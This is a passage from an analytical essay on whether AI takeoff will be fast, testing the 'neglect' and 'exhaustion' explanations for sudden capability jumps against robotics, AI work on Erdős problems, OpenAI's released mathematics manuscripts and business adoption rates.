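A small team's success in robotics could still count against the neglect explanation. If twenty people with an unfashionable method made robots reliable in unfamiliar homes while companies with billions of dollars remained stuck, both of Christiano's premises would fail, since robotics is crowded and obviously valuable. Yudkowsky would then have his example of an odd prototype overtaking a crowded field.

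Yudkowsky's view also allows for a threshold in usefulness. Suppose a robot attempts 100 jobs an hour and a person needs one minute to put each failure right. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, the number of robots that one person can look after is

$$N = \frac{60}{100(1-p)}$$

which is three robots at 80% reliability, six at 90% and 60 at 99%. The last nine percentage points increase the number tenfold, so robots could go from a curiosity to a huge business while their reliability improved steadily. A boom in sales would therefore not show that a capability had jumped. (Some failures, such as injuring someone, can't be put right in a minute, which raises the bar further.)

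For the test to be fair, somebody should set the rule before the result is known. RoboColosseum's fixed tasks would be a reasonable measure, since its organisers have published the training demonstrations and could repeat the tests every year. They should score partial progress as well as completed tasks, because a success rate that starts at zero provides no earlier trend for comparison. After two or three rounds, they could specify how large a gain would equal five or ten years of progress, and how small a team would have to be for its success to count against the neglect explanation. No such trend exists yet, so nobody can say whether π0.7 was ahead of trend.

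### Whether a leap in robotics would speed takeoff

Better robots would do little for the feedback loop in software. AI researchers write code and run experiments on chips, and neither task requires a robot. If AI could already do all of that research, clumsy robots wouldn't stop it from improving its own software.

Robots matter more for the larger feedback loops, because Davidson and colleagues think acceleration is more likely if robots also build the chip factories. But people would have to manufacture those robots first, which takes much longer than copying software.

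The effect on world output could be much larger. Suppose half of all work is physical and the economy needs both halves in fixed proportions. If AI did all the non-physical work for free and everyone moved into physical jobs, output could double, but it couldn't double again until physical work became more productive too. A long lag in robotics would therefore hold growth back, even if AI were very good at everything else.

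The timing of progress in robotics could then determine whether a takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test. If robots improved alongside software, growth would probably rise over several years and give people some warning. If robots stayed clumsy until AI had far surpassed human scientists and engineers, a late breakthrough could release much of the delayed growth at once. Output might then jump, as the Atlantic speed record did in 1919, even though AI's general ability had risen smoothly. Having to build hundreds of millions of robots would soften the jump, unless factories had already built large numbers that needed only better software.

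## Whether general models applied everywhere leave anything to catch up

A catch-up jump can happen only in a domain that lags behind the general frontier. According to the *exhaustion argument*, these gaps close as general models spread, and the jumps will stop when no gaps are left. Closing the gap in Go took a specialised program and a well-funded team, whereas a general model already works to some extent in most domains that people can put into words, and anyone with an internet connection can try one. Robotics lags partly because nobody has built good enough hands for robots or recorded enough movement, but most other work has no such obstacle.

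Trying general models on new problems has become easy. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, began giving batches of unsolved mathematics problems to publicly available models. By early January, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro had given them a solution to a problem for which nobody could find an existing solution. If people can search for gaps in their spare time, a gap that exists only because nobody has looked won't last long.

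The reply is that the general frontier keeps moving, and each new method leaves behind every domain it hasn't reached, including domains that caught up last year. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, an agent in which one part writes a proof and another checks it in a loop. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu helped develop this family of agents and chose the example, so the result is weak evidence of how often they help. But where such an agent does help, a field without one now lags, even though its own performance hasn't dropped.

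### A stock that drains or refills

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 40 domains lag and a quarter of them catch up each year, while new methods leave *b* more domains behind. If *S* is the number of lagging domains, then

$$S_{t+1} = 0.75\,S_t + b$$

If *b* is zero, the stock falls to 30 after a year and to about two after ten years, and eventually runs out. If *b* is three, the stock settles at 12, where three new domains replace the three (a quarter of 12) that catch up each year. The number of jumps then falls from ten a year to three and stays there.

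Faster spread doesn't change this. If half of the lagging domains caught up each year, the number of lagging domains would settle at six, and there would still be three jumps a year. Each jump would come sooner, since the average domain would wait two years instead of four. The jumps would also be smaller, unless the frontier sped up enough to offset the shorter wait. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a domain that waited four years at the pace before reasoning models would fall about 26 points behind. At the later pace, it would fall 28 points behind in two years.

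The exhaustion argument therefore holds only if *b* falls to zero. That could happen if every new method arrived inside a general model and improved all domains equally on the day the model was released. The gains would then appear in the general frontier, and no domain would fall behind. So far the gains have been uneven. The acceleration of 2024 appeared mainly in mathematics and programming, so it may have left other kinds of work further behind.

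### Why domains lag

Whether a gap can close suddenly depends on why it exists. If nobody has seriously tried existing methods in a domain, the first capable team to do so can produce a sudden gain. Other domains, such as robotics, lack data, and extra effort there helps only as fast as it produces more data.

In some domains, developers can't automatically check whether an answer is good. They can reward a model thousands of times an hour for code that passes its tests, but they might wait years to learn whether a piece of business advice was sound. Sometimes a method already works but few people have adopted it.

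Strictly speaking, only the domains where nobody has tried are neglected. Anyone who calls all four cases neglect will expect sudden gains in the wrong domains, because hiring more researchers doesn't instantly create missing data or a quick test of success.

Mathematics is a good field for isolating the effect of neglect because the other obstacles are small there. Models can learn from a vast published literature, and Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check every step. If neglect explains most of what AI has achieved in mathematics, AI should solve obscure problems easily and famous ones rarely.

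### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that listed 1,217 of them by September 2026, including 652 that were unsolved. A problem can be labeled "open" on the site even if nobody has tried to solve it. According to Sawhney and Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

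Some of AI's first successes were therefore on problems that people had already solved. Barreto and Price thought they had solved problem 333 at Christmas, until another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Liu notes that problem 397 had appeared in a Chinese selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad in 2012. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems, and Quanta Magazine reports that it found four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, and adds that an obscure problem isn't necessarily difficult.

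Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, agree that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. To set a harder test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Most of the conjectures had received a lot of attention from mathematicians.

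Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, and it had solved five by the time Epoch had spent over $220,000.

If a lack of attempts had been the only obstacle, the first attempt should have solved far more than two. But the result probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can take much more work than finding it. One 18-page proof by an OpenAI model grew to 1.2 million lines when translated into Lean.

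Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and links many of the solutions to a single OpenAI release that month. Astra had failed on twelve of the 17 in every attempt that Epoch first reported. Better models or more computing power probably account for most of those twelve solutions, since somebody had already tried AI on all of them.

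### A famous problem and an untried approach

The 18-page proof concerned a question that Erdős had asked in 1946. If someone places *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A suitably scaled square grid gives roughly

$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> pairs, where ε is fixed and greater than zero. In an explicit version worked out by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, ε is only about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, but any fixed amount refutes the conjecture.

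Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered this problem. But most of them had probably tried to prove Erdős right. According to Bloom, finding the counterexample required somebody to spend serious time trying to prove Erdős wrong, to think his grid was worth generalising, and to know a distant branch of number theory well enough to generalise it. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, believes that a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had assembled them to look for it, but nobody had a reason to do that.

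The result resembles a catch-up jump on the scale of a single problem, because the tools came from algebraic number theory. Whether neglect explains it depends on what one counts as the neglected area. Christiano counts the task itself, so he would have to call the problem crowded.

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of the kind of construction that eventually worked, but he found it daunting. Will Sawin explains that replacing the grid with one richer number system only gives Erdős's bound again. Nothing suggested that a sequence of ever richer systems would do better.

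Timothy Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. He guessed that this proof needed few hints, while the best-known theorem on a closely related problem would have needed many more. If he is right, AI was filling gaps in the literature that an expert could have filled with a few hints. But he also predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easy in hindsight.

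The proof also opened new gaps, as we would expect from the reply to the exhaustion argument. Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture.

In other cases, AI could already solve a problem before anyone asked it to. OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten open problems, including whether a kind of algebraic object called a non-sofic group exists. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two earlier models then proved the same result in ordinary chats. It helped that whoever prompted them knew that a proof existed and which way the answer went. Earlier work by human mathematicians also helped. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them, although OpenAI had claimed that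 the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published only the results it judged significant enough. The model's success rate can't be calculated from these figures because of that selection and because a family can cover several problems.

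No outside group had verified the collection. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking agent from the same family as Rethlas, found mistakes in 11 of the manuscripts.

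Nobody has counted how many of these problems had simply received little attention, and the clues conflict. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions. A question that nobody had asked before would be the most neglected kind, and answering it would inflate the count of successes.

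But OpenAI also claimed advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Each problem carries a $1 million prize, and mathematicians have studied them all intensively. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If that proof holds up, neglect in any ordinary sense can't explain it.

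Evidence from a wider survey is also mixed. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) identified 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and classed 510 as fully resolved. Of the 329 problems with a recorded date, only 92 were from before 2000. A problem's age is a rough guide to how much attention it has received, since people may have forgotten an old problem within a year and studied a new one intensively.

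OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its failures, as Sutherland has asked it to. Researchers could then sort the 4,000 problems by how many earlier papers addressed each one. If the success rate fell steeply as the number of papers rose, neglect would explain most of the successes. If it hardly fell, AI would have become better at mathematics in general.

Two companies have been making this progress, which makes a single secret discovery a less likely explanation. Days after OpenAI announced its unit-distance result, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

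### Where nobody can check the answer quickly

Even Lean doesn't remove the need for human judgement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but people still have to work out what the computer checked.

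Checking proofs is slower without Lean. First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research, asks for proofs in ordinary language. In its second round, thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions, and the organisers will need a similar effort for every new system they test. Many other fields have no agreed standard of proof for referees to apply.

AI's ability has been uneven even within mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that number theory, combinatorics and graph theory have been more accessible to models than other areas. In May, Daniel Litt said that AI's impact on algebraic and arithmetic geometry had been minimal, though he didn't expect that to last. He argued that every problem in his area gets too little attention because so few people work there, but that many of the problems need new theory, not just a clever argument. So more attempts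 might solve fewer of them than an optimist would expect.

### Slow adoption and slow capability

The US Census Bureau found that 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026. The other 78% may not need a better model to benefit from AI. Their employees may lack training, or their managers may not trust the results. If they all adopted AI tomorrow, output would rise even if the models didn't improve.

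The rise would probably be modest. Suppose all firms are the same size and AI makes each firm that uses it 10% more productive. Going from 22% to 100% adoption would raise total output by about 8%, and only once. To double output through adoption alone, AI would have to make each user about 2.8 times as productive:

$$\frac{1 + g}{1 + 0.22g} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g \approx 1.8$$

The survey counts a firm as an AI user even if it relies on AI for only one task, so it misses much of the remaining room for growth. If AI use or output rises quickly, observers should check whether models have improved before calling the rise a jump in capability.

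### Which gaps matter for takeoff

A gap matters for takeoff if closing it would strengthen the feedback loop or greatly increase world output. Solving forgotten mathematics problems does neither directly, although the skill involved may be useful in AI research. Robotics matters mainly for the feedback loops that involve factories. Slow adoption delays visible growth, so it could hide rapid progress in capability from anyone using Christiano's test.

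Work that a computer can't check quickly matters most, because it includes parts of AI research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. The difficulty of checking work also holds back many domains. In the illustration with 40 domains, each one catches up separately. But if eight of the final 12 lagged because nobody could check success automatically, one training method that solved this problem could bring all eight forward together. The exhaustion argument doesn't account for the large jump that a few remaining gaps can still produce if they have the same cause.

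Christiano's premises suggest that such a method would arrive in stages, because every leading AI company would profit from it. Yudkowsky could answer that it may depend on one trick that nobody has found. First Proof offers a little evidence that progress would come in stages. In its first round, in February 2026, experts accepted about five of ten solutions from OpenAI's model and six of ten from Google DeepMind's. In the second, seven of ten problems received at least one passing grade from the referees. But the problems and grading differed between rounds, and a proof is easier to judge than a research plan. A better test would be to have AI systems choose between proposed experiments, and then have researchers run them.
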